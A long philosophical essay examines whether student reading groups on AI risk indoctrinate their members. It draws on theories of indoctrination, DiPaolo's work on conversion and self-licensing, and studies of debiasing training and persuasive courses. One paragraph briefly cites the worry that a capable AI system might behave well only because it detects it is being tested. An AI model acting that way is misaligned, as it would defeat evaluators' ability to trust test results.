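Callan and Arena define indoctrination by its outcome, closed-minded belief. On their account, a person believes something closed-mindedly if she is too emotionally attached to its truth to give due regard to the available reasons against it. Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness more broadly, as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. Her definition also covers someone who feels no great attachment to her view but ignores critics because she is sure her calculation is correct.

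A student like Beddor's Fred is the standard counterexample to a pure outcome theory. His teacher goes through the evidence that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, considers other explanations and answers every question. Fred becomes dogmatic about the asteroid anyway, because he thinks it's a cool idea. It would be unfair to say the teacher indoctrinated him. Beddor therefore adds a second condition, that the way of teaching must systematically tend to make people dogmatic. On this definition, one dogmatic graduate of a course on AI risk is very little evidence of indoctrination, and a critic would need to show a pattern across many students.

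Casement puts more weight on the individual learner. In one of his cases, a teacher presents three views about stealing and tries not to favour any. His own opinion shows through, and some students adopt it because they are in awe of him. Casement calls this indoctrination, even though the teacher didn't intend it. Beddor would first ask whether such teaching usually has this effect. That question is better for judging a programme, while Casement's emphasis is more useful for judging Ruth's own belief.

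All outcome theories have to say which alternatives are relevant, since nobody has time to consider everything. Ranalli mentions two answers. The first is that an alternative is relevant if it is objectively likely to be true. If AI is in fact very dangerous, Ruth could then dismiss the view that it is safe without being closed-minded, but no one could tell whether she was closed-minded without first settling the dispute about AI. The second is that an alternative is relevant if the person has good reason to think it likely. This is easier to apply. Ruth has a reason to consider the view that the risk is small, because she knows that capable researchers hold it. She has no such reason to consider the view that the Earth is flat.

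Battaly also argues that closed-mindedness can be a virtue in a hostile environment, where much of what people hear would mislead them. A believer in AI risk might say that AI companies, which have enormous sums at stake, have created such an environment. That could justify some distrust of company statements, but not ignoring critics who have no stake in the companies. A believer who stops listening will also have trouble discovering that she is wrong about the environment, if she is.

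### Ranalli on insulation

Ranalli's own theory, in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022), defines indoctrination by both its outcome and its cause, as instilling closed-minded belief through "epistemically insulating content", which is teaching that includes the message that seriously considering the alternatives is irrational or wrong. The teaching doesn't have to be false, ideological or unethical, or to bypass the student's reason. A teacher could indoctrinate students into liberal democracy as well as fascism. Big Think's *The philosophy of indoctrination and how to fix it* adds that, on Ranalli's view, the indoctrinated can be sharp, articulate and well educated.

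This makes the theory well suited to groups that value argument. The list of ten objections and answers becomes insulating if the facilitator adds that anyone who still objects after reading the answers is confused or arguing in bad faith, but it is not insulating by itself.

That remark would present doubt as irrational. When a belief is about catastrophe, it is also tempting to present doubt as immoral. The facilitator might say that it is reckless to entertain the idea that AI is safe when everyone's life is at stake. She could easily confuse this with the more reasonable claim that it is reckless to build a technology without precautions if there is a 5% chance it will kill everyone. But that claim is about what to do, and it leaves open whether the chance is 5% or 0.05%. She can argue forcefully for precautions without insulating the belief, as long as she doesn't treat the inquiry itself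 as reckless. She might reply that public doubt delays regulation and so leads to deaths. Even then, she would have a reason to be careful about what she says in public, but hardly any reason to keep ten students from thinking the question through in a seminar.

*Indoctrination, Insulation, and Closed-Minded Belief* (2023), a student thesis, objects that Ranalli's definition covers only insulation that works through the student's wish to be rational or moral. Other motives can close a mind just as much, as when Ruth avoids critics because she is afraid of losing her friends. The thesis's own definition therefore includes any belief that motivates closed-mindedness, for whatever reason. This covers more of what can go wrong in a close-knit group, but makes indoctrination harder to distinguish from an ordinary reluctance to upset friends.

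The publisher's description of Ranalli (2025), *The Philosophy of Indoctrination*, lists a wider range of things that can lead people to systematically neglect relevant alternatives, "whether by accident or by design": institutions, technological systems, ideologies and individual actions. Ranalli also argues that indoctrination is always harmful, even when the resulting belief is true, because it disrespects people as thinkers. If he is right, organisers can't defend teaching that insulates people from alternatives by pointing out that AI really is dangerous.

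### Taylor on shared responsibility

Taylor (2017), in *Indoctrination and Social Context*, thinks most outcome theories are too narrow because they describe one teacher and one student. She defines indoctrination as a complex system of teaching in which people with authority contribute to producing or reinforcing closed-mindedness. For teaching to count as indoctrination, the students must end up closed-minded, and the people who teach them must have more authority than they do.

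On this account, indoctrination can result from several decisions that each look defensible. Suppose the person who compiles Ruth's reading list leaves out the best critic, assuming the facilitator will bring him up, but the facilitator keeps to the list. A visiting speaker assumes the students dealt with their doubts weeks ago and talks only about research. A careers adviser then treats the danger as something everyone accepts. If Ruth can no longer take the critic seriously, Taylor would say that all four people contributed to her indoctrination. Dahlbeck notes that Taylor still holds the individual teacher partly responsible.

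Taylor thinks closed-mindedness threatens understanding as well as knowledge. Ruth might be right about the danger and still understand the subject poorly, for instance if she can't explain why informed people doubt that the goals of advanced AI systems would conflict with ours.

The condition about authority is harder to apply to a student group. Ruth's facilitator took the course only a year ago and can't grade her. But the writers on the reading list may be famous, and the people who award paid research fellowships have power over students who want one. Taylor's account therefore fits a large programme with several stages better than it fits ten students and a list of readings.

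Carreon (2023), in *A method-based corruptionist account of indoctrination*, replies to both Taylor and White that indoctrination requires no particular intention or outcome. On this account, a corrupting way of teaching is indoctrination if it enables a system to instil beliefs without question and could lead to closed-mindedness. An inspector could use this definition to assess a course before its graduates had time to become dogmatic. The drawback is that the word "could" makes the definition very broad, since almost any persuasive course could close somebody's mind.

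### Raimondi on explaining evidence away

In a master's-level thesis at University College London, supervised by Simpson, Raimondi argues that philosophers have been wrong to treat indoctrination as a bad form of teaching. She follows Yaffe in treating it as a form of manipulation, in which the manipulator changes how a person responds to reasons. She also argues that indoctrination is as much a danger to adults as to children.

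Raimondi's main example is a brother and sister under a totalitarian regime who come across a pamphlet listing the leader's crimes. The brother skims it and throws it away because he is sure that anyone who criticises the leader is lying or stupid. The sister reads every word. When she learns that many people feel oppressed, she concludes that they need more discipline, and she ends up admiring the leader more. Both have the evidence, but neither lets it count against the leader. Raimondi calls this a defective pattern of response to reasons.

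A good article arguing that AI risk is overblown could be Ruth's equivalent of the pamphlet. She would resemble the brother if she dismissed the author as someone who hadn't done the reading, and the sister if she took the article as proof that even clever people can't face the danger. But she has already lowered her estimate once because of a critic, so she doesn't show the pattern.

Raimondi finds the same pattern in people nobody has manipulated. Members of an echo chamber can develop it by discrediting outsiders together. Some beliefs, which she calls "sticky", produce it by their content alone. A believer in a conspiracy theory, for example, can always attribute missing evidence to a cover-up. Indoctrination differs in that a manipulator with influence and formal authority instils the pattern and steps in whenever the person begins to waver. By that standard, a circle of students with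 a peer facilitator would at worst be an echo chamber, though Ruth's reasoning would be just as defective as if she had been indoctrinated.

AI risk belief could also become sticky. A common worry is that a capable system might behave well during tests because it has worked out that people are testing it. Someone who relies heavily on this idea can explain away any amount of good behaviour. The worry is reasonable, since good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the system might be pretending. It becomes a defect when the believer can't name a result from any kind of test that would reassure her.

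### One change at a time

On most of these definitions, the fair version of Ruth's group doesn't indoctrinate her. The exception is a content theory that counts belief in AI risk as an ideology regardless of how it's taught. The table shows what would happen if the group changed in only one respect. "If her mind closes" means Ruth stops taking critics seriously as a result.

| Definition | Organisers drop the critics from the reading list | Facilitator calls doubters reckless because of the stakes | Facilitator hides her aim of recruiting for AI safety |
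|---|---|---|---|
| Content (Wilson) | Only if the group now treats the danger as certain | Only if the group now treats the danger as certain | No |
| Intention (White) | Only if they did it to make the belief unshakeable | Only if she wants the belief to be unshakeable | No |
| Method (bypassing reason) | Partly, since students weigh a one-sided case | Yes, to the extent that shame replaces reasons | Slightly, since students can't allow for her bias |
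| Outcome (dogmatism) | If her mind closes | If her mind closes | If her mind closes |
| Ranalli (2022) | No, because an omission carries no message about doubt | If her mind closes | No |
| Taylor | If her mind closes and the organisers have authority | If her mind closes and the facilitator has authority | Not by itself |
| Raimondi | No, because withholding information leaves her reasoning intact | If she learns to explain evidence away; an echo chamber if no one has formal authority | No, though it gives the facilitator a motive |

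The hidden aim changes the fewest verdicts, because a student can be deceived about why someone is teaching her and still weigh the arguments well. This may be surprising given the "bait-and-switch" charge against effective altruism. Hiding the aim is still dishonest, and if Ruth found out, she would have good reason to recheck the facilitator's choice of readings.

Dropping the critics can do more damage, but the damage is fairly easy to repair. Ruth may not know the best objections, but that doesn't make her closed-minded. If a friend sends her a critic's article and she reads it carefully, she will end up close to where the fair course would have left her.

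Calling doubters reckless interferes with that repair. Ruth would open the article already feeling that taking it seriously would be irresponsible, so an omission and a warning against doubt are much worse together than either is alone. The warning may also come late. Ruth could have formed her belief for good reasons by week four and become closed-minded about it in week seven. She would then no longer revise it when the evidence changed, and evidence about AI changes quickly.

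### Whether anyone can draw the line

Some philosophers doubt that definitions can settle disputes about indoctrination. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel describes a familiar stalemate in which one side calls a book indoctrination, the other denies it, and each thinks the other is ideologically motivated. Philosophers have proposed neutral criteria to help, such as closed-mindedness or the bypassing of reason, but Pavel argues that these fail in the cases where people need them.

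One of Pavel's examples is a teacher in Idaho whose school told her to take down a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here", with drawings of raised hands in different skin tones. It is unclear what it would mean for a seven-year-old to hold that message open-mindedly, and bare walls would also influence the children in some direction. At university, a lecturer has to decide whether a political philosophy course includes Marx, and the students can't properly assess that choice without becoming professional philosophers themselves. Looking at the student's wider surroundings, as Taylor recommends, doesn't remove the difficulty. Pavel suspects that people would be less wary of closed-minded attachment to individual liberty than of closed-minded religious devotion, because they judge one belief to be better than the other. She concludes that talk of indoctrination lets people settle what schools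 should teach without defending their answer.

The same difficulty arises with Ruth's reading list. A course of eight evenings has to leave out nearly everything. Someone who thinks AI risk is a fantasy will find two critics far too few, while someone who thinks the danger is obvious may think two is more than enough. They disagree about how good the critics' arguments are, and no definition of indoctrination will settle that.

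Harvey (1997), in *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community*, argues that liberal education, which exposes students to criticism of every view, indoctrinates them into a particular style of believing. Many conservative communitarians fear exactly what many liberals regard as freedom from indoctrination. Harvey supports liberal education but denies that a cleverer definition could remove the indoctrinating element. His argument applies readily to a group that teaches people to state beliefs as probabilities and revise them often. Such a group may leave every conclusion open and still teach its members to regard people who reason differently as unserious.

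Dahlbeck goes further and defends some indoctrination. Drawing on Spinoza, he argues that human reason is too weak to control dangerous passions by itself, so education has to use other emotions to keep a community stable. Because his argument rests on a society's need for stability, it does little to justify indoctrination in a voluntary course on a disputed technical question.

*Does Indoctrination Still Matter?* (Hand, 2025) defends the traditional view that indoctrination is a distinctive vice of teaching, and rejects the objections that it is impossible, unavoidable or sometimes desirable. A defender of this view can also answer Pavel with Beddor's examples. The re-education centre and an ordinary biology course teach the same theory, so the difference between them can't be a disguised dispute about content. Pavel is right that reasoning has to start from something unsupported by reasons,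 and that all teaching shapes people in ways they can't fully examine. It doesn't follow that all teaching does this equally, or that nobody can recognise the worst cases.

Her criticism is strongest when the complaint is about what a course leaves out, because people need to know something about AI to judge how much a missing argument matters and so whether leaving it out was unfair. It is weaker when the complaint is that a facilitator calls doubt reckless. A believer and a sceptic could agree that the facilitator shouldn't do this, even if they disagree about the size of the risk, as long as both accept that a view with many competent supporters deserves a hearing. Harvey's problem has a similar partial answer. Members can more easily escape a style of reasoning if questioning that style is part of it than if doing so is forbidden, provided that they really do question it.

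Ranalli keeps the concept of indoctrination but shares some of Pavel's suspicion of public accusations. He regards them as political propaganda, which can help produce the closed-mindedness that the accusers complain about. If a politician tells voters that people who worry about AI have been indoctrinated, the voters may conclude that they needn't consider those people's arguments, so the politician's message could also be insulating by Ranalli's own definition.

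## Whether having changed one's mind answers the charge

Most people who believe in AI risk first heard of it as students or adults, and many say an argument changed their minds. If someone tells Ruth that she believes in the danger only because of her reading group, she can answer that she thought a catastrophe very unlikely when she joined and changed her mind after hearing better reasons.

DiPaolo (2020), in *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness*, calls the reply that one has changed one's mind the "conversion defense". He starts from the complaint that someone only believes what her upbringing taught her, which seems not to apply to a convert who rejected her upbringing. DiPaolo argues that a certain kind of convert escapes challenges about where her belief came from. But he also argues that many of these challenges are really about closed-mindedness, and that her conversion may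 make her more vulnerable to those.

### Three kinds of convert

DiPaolo distinguishes indoctrinating, voluntaristic and reflective conversions. In an indoctrinating conversion, practices such as deterrence and allegiance-building produce the new belief. Voluntaristic converts want to believe and get themselves to do so. Pascal advised unbelievers to do this by behaving as if they already had faith. Reflective converts change their minds because they have critically examined the case for the new view. C. S. Lewis described himself as a reluctant convert to belief in God, so his conversion at least wasn't voluntaristic.

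Suppose two other members of Ruth's group, Nadia and Owen, also changed their minds. Nadia noticed that the others warmed to her whenever her estimate of the risk went up and changed the subject when she raised a doubt. By week eight she believed, though she couldn't say which argument had persuaded her. Owen was bored with his economics degree and wanted to do something important. He liked the people, hoped they were right, and read whatever made their case look stronger. Ruth read the critics as well as the believers, looked up the experiments the facilitator described, and changed her mind when she could no longer answer the argument.

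Owen could dread AI killing everyone and still want to believe it was possible, because the belief came with friends, a purpose and a possible career.

All three can sincerely say "I used to be a sceptic, and an argument changed my mind". This is no defence for Nadia, because her new belief has a questionable origin, just as her old one did. Owen would probably have come to believe whether or not the arguments were any good, so his change of mind is poor evidence that they are. Only a reflective convert like Ruth escapes a challenge about the origins of her belief, because she would have stayed a sceptic if the reasons had been much worse.

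Someone who changed her mind through reflection escapes the charge of indoctrination only to the extent that she reflected well, and someone else chose most of what she reflected on. Most real participants will also have mixed reasons for being convinced. A student can find an argument convincing partly because it is good and partly because she likes the person presenting it, and she may not be able to tell how much each contributed.

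### An open mind that closes later

People often challenge the origins of a belief in the middle of an argument. Ruth dismisses an objection, and her flatmate says, "You only think that because of your reading group." The flatmate may mean that Ruth isn't listening now, and may not care much about what happened in those eight weeks. If so, Ruth can't answer her by describing how carefully she listened two years ago.

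An open-minded person can also reason her way into a worldview that makes her less open. After hearing both sides fairly, Ruth might conclude that AI companies pay for much of the published doubt about the danger, and later that such doubt leads to deaths. Accepting both claims would give her a ready excuse for ignoring the next critic. The result would resemble the insulation Ranalli describes, except that Ruth would have created much of it herself.

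DiPaolo (2021), in *I'm, like, a very smart person*, describes how a convert can become closed-minded without noticing. An agnostic studies religion from every side, becomes convinced that God exists and grows famous for his open-minded conversion. He then starts dismissing hard questions from his audiences. When serious critics publish replies, he doesn't read them, because he assumes they have misunderstood him. Eventually he regards anyone who disagrees as an unserious thinker. He doesn't see any of this as closed-minded because he is well known for being open-minded.

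Each step is small, and DiPaolo compares the process to the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. The convert was right that he had been open at first. His mistake was to interpret everything he did afterwards in light of that openness.

### Credits, credentials and mistakes about them

DiPaolo calls the convert's mistake epistemic self-licensing. The idea comes from research on moral self-licensing, in which past good behaviour seems to free people to behave worse. His moral example is Donna, who gave to charity last month and wants to spend this month's money on herself. She might think that doing so would be selfish but that she has earned some selfishness. Or she might think that it isn't selfish, because her donations show that she is generous. Psychologists call the first a moral credit and the second a credential. DiPaolo is mainly interested in credentials.

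On his definition, a person self-licenses an action if she does it at least partly because she believes her credentials "switch" it from bad to acceptable. A credential can be a qualification, a past action, a relationship or membership of a group. The convert thinks that because he has changed his mind before, his refusal to read critics isn't closed-minded. If he thought it was closed-minded but that he had earned the right to it, he would be using a credit rather than a credential.

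Self-licensing is sometimes correct. An expert can reasonably keep her view when a novice disagrees, because she knows more. It goes right when the person has the credential and the credential really does make the action acceptable. DiPaolo lists four ways in which it goes wrong:

- Credential confusion: someone mistakes a credential she has for one she lacks. DiPaolo's example is a person who thinks that having a Black friend shows she isn't prejudiced. Owen would be making this mistake if he thought that he had few biases because he could name forty of them.
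- Credential deficiency: someone simply lacks the credential. Nadia may remember having been a committed sceptic when in fact she had hardly thought about AI before week one.
- Irrelevance: the credential has no bearing on the action. A member who gives a tenth of her income to charity may be generous, but this doesn't make it fair-minded to dismiss a critic unread.
- Overextension: a credential that excuses some actions is used to excuse others. An Italian comedian may think that being Italian makes it acceptable for him to tell derogatory jokes about Black people as well as Italians. A physicist who thinks that his training qualifies him to settle questions about AI may be making the same error.

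DiPaolo also warns that other people can encourage these errors. He calls this "emboldening" and describes it as the mirror image of gaslighting. An emboldener makes someone trust his own judgement too much, rather than too little, so that he feels free to ignore people who know more. A facilitator would be doing something like this if she told ten undergraduates that they already think more clearly than most professors. She might only mean to encourage them, but a student who believed her would find it easier to dismiss expert criticism.

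### Whether people really license themselves

DiPaolo notes that researchers had called moral licensing effects reliable, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to rest an argument on recent findings without evidence that they are robust. He says readers can, if necessary, treat epistemic self-licensing as something that may or may not occur but would be open to criticism if it did.

Later results have justified the caution. DiPaolo takes the distinction between credits and credentials from a 2001 paper by Monin and Miller. In one of its experiments, people who first had a chance to hire a candidate from a disadvantaged group later expressed preferences that looked more prejudiced. In *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues repeated that experiment with 932 Americans and found almost no effect in a scenario about ethnicity and the opposite effect in one about gender.

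Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of experiments from the wider literature, usually with two and a half times the original number of participants. Of the 25 findings they examined, 73% had originally shown licensing, but only 8% did in the replications. Another 20% showed the reverse effect, which psychologists call consistency, in which people who had behaved well went on behaving well. The remaining 72% showed no clear effect.

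All of those replications took place online, which may matter. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 experiments in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found a licensing effect of about half a standard deviation when other people observed the participants and roughly zero when nobody did. This would explain why so many online studies failed. It also fits DiPaolo's convert, who has an audience and a reputation. If licensing does happen in AI risk communities, it is more likely in seminars and public forums than in a student's private reading.

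These experiments concern moral behaviour, and a reputation for open-mindedness may work differently. *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (Ottati, Price and colleagues, 2015) offers a closer parallel. Its "earned dogmatism" hypothesis is that social norms entitle experts to be relatively dogmatic, so people who feel like experts become more closed-minded. But someone who thinks she has earned the right to be dogmatic is relying on a credit, while DiPaolo's convert doesn't think he is being dogmatic at all.

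A critic therefore can't assume that a convert's pride in being open-minded has made her less so. The results on consistency give some support to the opposite guess, that a person who thinks of herself as open-minded will try to live up to it. Mullen and Monin's review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), suggests when to expect each effect. People tend to stay consistent when they think about the values behind what they did, and to feel free to lapse when they think about what they have accomplished. On this view, it is safer for a group to tell its members "we try to notice when we're wrong" than "you've done the training". However, the review drew this pattern from the literature that has since replicated poorly, so it is only a reasonable guess.

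### Training in bias and calibration

Rationalists and many effective altruists study how reasoning goes wrong, and some practise calibration, which means matching their confidence to how often they turn out to be right. Defenders can point to this training as a protection that most religious or political groups don't offer. A critic could reply that the training gives members one more reason to think their critics are the biased ones.

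There is some evidence for the protection. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 participants. Training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, which is a small benefit. All of the trials had an unclear or high risk of producing skewed results, and it remains uncertain whether students reason better outside the classroom.

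One experiment is also relevant to the worry about credentials. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 40-minute session on common biases to 71 professionals who assess dangers such as floods and pandemics for a European government, and to 118 master's students. The session included a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Before and after the session, participants took tests of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. They also rated how biased they were compared with the average person.

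Confirmation bias fell in both groups. Participants also became slightly less convinced that they were less biased than other people, although most still thought so. If the session had mainly supplied a credential, they should have become more convinced. The professionals had no higher opinion of their own objectivity than the students did, though the researchers had expected them to. This suggests that training reduces bias a little without making people more confident in their own objectivity. But everyone took the training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the tests twice. A 40-minute session is also very different from years in a community whose members admire each other for clear thinking.

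In the same study, how unbiased participants thought they were was unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed, and those whose self-image changed most after training were not the ones whose reasoning had improved most. So Owen's feeling that he has become more objective is almost no evidence of whether he has.

Some people close to the rationalist community noticed the danger long ago. *The smart are more biased to think they are less biased*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes clever contrarians who reject an expert consensus on the grounds that biases have misled the experts. They believe they have escaped those biases because they are intelligent and can name them. This closely resembles epistemic self-licensing. The post quotes a 2012 paper by West, Meserve and Stanovich, which found that people with higher cognitive ability were, if anything,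 more inclined to think themselves less biased than others.

Readers can easily exaggerate that finding. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post, says the magazine misrepresented it as a claim that smart people are more biased in general. According to the paper, most biases are weaker in people with greater cognitive ability, but the belief in one's own objectivity is an exception.

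Calibration training can lead people to trust good forecasters on questions their records don't cover. Suppose Ruth has made 200 forecasts about elections, product launches and exam results, and her record is excellent. Her friends have good reason to listen to her next election forecast. But she learned from frequent, quick feedback, and there is none on whether AI will cause human extinction. Her record may show that she is honest about uncertainty and careful with numbers, but it doesn't show that her 40% estimate of the chance of extinction is any better than a critic's 2%.

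### Telling protection from licence

Suppose Ruth and Owen attend the same workshop on bias, and a respected researcher then argues in a long article that AI risk is small. Neither of them reads it. That alone proves little, since nobody has time to read everything, so a friend asks them why. Ruth says the article seems to repeat an argument she answered in March, and she explains her answer. Owen says he has worked hard on being open-minded, so if the critics had a good case, they would have persuaded him by now. Ruth has given a reason about the article that the friend can check, while Owen has only described himself.

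What people say about their reasons isn't always reliable, because they may be rationalising, which DiPaolo distinguishes from self-licensing. A rationaliser gives reasons that didn't actually move her. Ruth could have skipped the article out of boredom and thought of the argument from March afterwards. Her behaviour over a year or two is better evidence than any single explanation:

- Does she still read capable critics, or did she read most of them before she made up her mind?
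- Can she state a critic's argument in a way that the critic would accept?
- Has her estimate ever gone down as well as up? If new evidence only ever moves it one way, she may be explaining the rest away.
- Does she look for bias in arguments she likes? A person who finds motivated reasoning only among sceptics is using her training as a weapon.
- Does she accept checks that would only be necessary if she were biased?

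DiPaolo illustrates the last of these with a scientist on a hiring committee. The scientist knows that hiding candidates' identities reduces bias, but decides that his training in objectivity makes it unnecessary. He is right that he has had the training, but knowing this leads him to ignore a warning that would have helped him. The organisers of a research fellowship could make the same mistake by letting selectors see how likely each applicant thinks an AI catastrophe is, because they trust themselves not to favour people who agree with them. DiPaolo recommends that institutions make such choices instead of leaving them to individuals. An organiser who hides the answers even though she trusts her own fairness is better protected against bias than one who relies on having taken a course.

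An experiment could separate the effects more cleanly. Researchers could randomly assign students to a bias workshop, to the same workshop followed by a message that they now reason better than most people, or to neither. Each student, whether a believer or a sceptic, would then receive a strong article against their own view of AI risk. If the workshop protects against bias, both trained groups should read the article more carefully and describe it more accurately than the untrained students. If the credential does harm, students who received the message should do worse than those who only took the workshop. Given what Rotella and colleagues found, it would be worth running part of the experiment in front of an audience.

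### People who stop believing

Some converts later give up the belief. Suppose Jonas ran a reading group for three years, stopped believing in AI risk and now writes against it. He often says, "I used to believe all this, so I know the arguments." A conversion can't show that the new belief is true, because Ruth and Jonas converted to opposite views about whether the danger is substantial.

His conversion could have been any of the three kinds. He may have worked through the arguments again and found a step that fails. He may have taken a job where colleagues laughed at "doomers" and picked up their opinion, much as Nadia picked up the group's. Or he may have been tired of being frightened and wanted a reason to stop, since relief can motivate a belief as well as purpose can.

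Jonas saw how the group treated doubt, so his testimony on that subject is worth more than an outsider's, although a bitter departure could colour it. But he claims too much if he treats three years of running meetings as expertise in machine learning. If he left in 2023, his knowledge of the arguments and evidence may also be out of date, because AI systems have changed a great deal since then.

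The same questions about Ruth's reading and her estimates apply to Jonas. If a believer sends him a new experiment and he replies that he has heard it all before, he is doing what Owen did with the critic's article. If he reads it and explains why it doesn't change his mind, his former membership no longer matters much, and the two of them can argue about the experiment.

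## How ordinary disciplines shape the beliefs of their students

Biology students mostly learn from a textbook, trust the lecturer and do practical classes in which everybody knows the right result beforehand. A fair comparison between an AI risk reading group and a biology course has to use this kind of teaching, but people who compare the two tend to picture biology students weighing the evidence for evolution and making up their own minds.

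### Kuhn on dogma

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and the essay *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963) that scientific training works partly because it is narrow. Physics students hardly ever read Newton or Einstein. They read textbooks, which present the current theory, work through some problems and then set very similar exercises. A student who has seen how to analyse a ball rolling down a slope learns to treat a pendulum as the same kind of problem, long before she could defend the principles behind either. Kuhn called these model solutions "exemplars". In the essay he described this training as a "dogmatic initiation in a pre-established tradition", and in the book he suggested that only orthodox theology might be narrower.

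He meant this partly as praise. Scientists who agree on the foundations don't have to keep arguing about them, so they can spend years on details that would otherwise seem too small to bother with. Their exact expectations also help them notice when something is wrong. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Without confidence in the theory, few people would have done such laborious calculations or cared about such a small discrepancy. The same confidence kept many of them looking for an undiscovered planet for decades, until Einstein explained the shift with a new theory in 1915.

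Defenders of AI risk programmes could point out that physics lecturers give much less time to basic doubts than Ruth's group does. But Kuhn's defence of dogma depends on what physicists do with it. They work on puzzles with definite answers, and their measurements can show that they are wrong. A group that copied the narrow training without such puzzles would have little to alert its members to their mistakes.

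Kuhn pointed out that students of history, philosophy and social science read original works as well as textbooks, and encounter competing answers that they eventually have to judge for themselves. AI research has some puzzles like those of physics, such as whether a particular system learned the goal its developers intended. The question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction isn't that kind of puzzle, so a course on it should look more like a history seminar than a physics lecture.

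### Learning to reason before one can question reasons

Even in a history seminar, students have to take some things for granted. Education is supposed to produce people who hold beliefs for good reasons, but students can't assess reasons without some principles of reasoning, so they have to accept those principles before they can assess them. Ranalli calls this the "paradox of indoctrination" and credits it to Macmillan's *On Certainty and indoctrination* (1983).

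In those notes, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who keeps interrupting his teacher to ask whether the table is still there when nobody is looking at it, or whether the Earth existed a hundred years ago. The teacher can't produce evidence that would satisfy him, because he hasn't yet learned what counts as evidence, so she can only tell him to stop interrupting. Once he has learned some history, he can sensibly ask whether a particular battle took place.

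*‘They just say so!’ Second language teaching and the acquisition of certainties* (Ariso Salgado, 2024) applies the idea to language teachers. A student who asks why English speakers say "on Monday" but "in March" may have to settle for the answer that they just do, although the philosopher Harvey Siegel had claimed that teachers must give reasons whenever students ask. According to PhilArchive's summary of a 2018 paper, Ariso argued that teaching children to ignore alternatives is sometimes necessary, and suggested that philosophers avoid the word "indoctrination".

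This is a weaker excuse in Ruth's case than in a child's, because she can compare the group's standards with others she knows. Suppose the facilitator teaches that a 1% chance of an enormous disaster can matter more than a 50% chance of a moderate one. Philosophers and economists have long argued about that principle, and a second-year chemistry student could follow the argument. The facilitator may reasonably ask newcomers to accept it for an evening so the discussion can start. Statistics lecturers similarly teach beginners to call a result significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, but good lecturers later explain that the 5% rule is only a convention.

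### How far a short course moves people

There is good evidence that even one class can change what students believe. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, between two topics. One group read an article arguing that eating meat from factory farms is wrong, and the other read one arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each student then had one 50-minute discussion class on the topic and could watch a related film at home.

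About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts, covering 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, this fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed the same in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted that purchases wouldn't detectably change, partly because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but report eating it at about the same rate.

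The class had some of the features that critics dislike in AI risk courses. The only required reading argued for one side, and every teaching assistant who led a discussion about meat was a vegetarian, as some told their students. The researchers reply that philosophers often set a one-sided reading when most students start out disagreeing with it, and that the assistants raised objections in class. Organisers of an AI risk course could say the same if most of their students arrive as sceptics. But the first experiment couldn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the people presenting it.

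In a second experiment, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer used assistants with a variety of diets and showed graphic footage of factory farms to only half of the 730 students (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage had no detectable effect on opinions. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, while a comparison group's purchases didn't change. The opinion figures have no comparison group this time, so they are weaker evidence than the first experiment's.

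Opinions moved even in classes where the assistant admitted to eating meat, which suggests that the argument itself had some effect. The assistant's own view seems to have mattered too. On a seven-point scale, students whose assistants said they were vegetarian were afterward about half a point more opposed to meat than those whose assistants said they weren't. The assistants weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the classes may explain part of the gap. The students also seem to have influenced one another. At the end of each class they could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. One assistant saw a student stand up and announce their pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

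If a course on AI risk works similarly, a facilitator's known opinion and a few enthusiastic classmates may matter more than how frightening the readings are. These experiments don't show how long the new opinions last. The researchers had hoped to look for effects after a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it.

Experienced adults whose job is to weigh arguments can change too. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied an intensive economics course that almost half of US federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. They used published opinions from the federal appeal courts and a million sentencing decisions to estimate how each judge changed after attending. The judges began to use more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. Sympathetic judges were probably not the only ones who signed up, since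 the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and the organisers admitted them first come, first served.

According to an earlier draft of the study (2022), the course lasted two to three weeks and got most of its money from businesses and conservative foundations. The lecturers were eminent economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. In the draft, judges who had never attended the course also used more economic language after sitting on a case with a colleague who had.

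Ash and colleagues argue that economics was especially persuasive because it is a rigorous social science. That may be true, but the judges didn't necessarily become better informed. A short course can move people by the wrong amount even when its teachers are eminent and their discipline is respected. The teaching on crime used a model by the economist Gary Becker, in which a severe punishment can make up for a low chance of getting caught. The draft cites more recent work suggesting that swift, certain and fair punishment may deter crime much better than severe punishment. Some defendants may therefore have received longer sentences because of a theory that researchers have since qualified.

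### Teaching or selection

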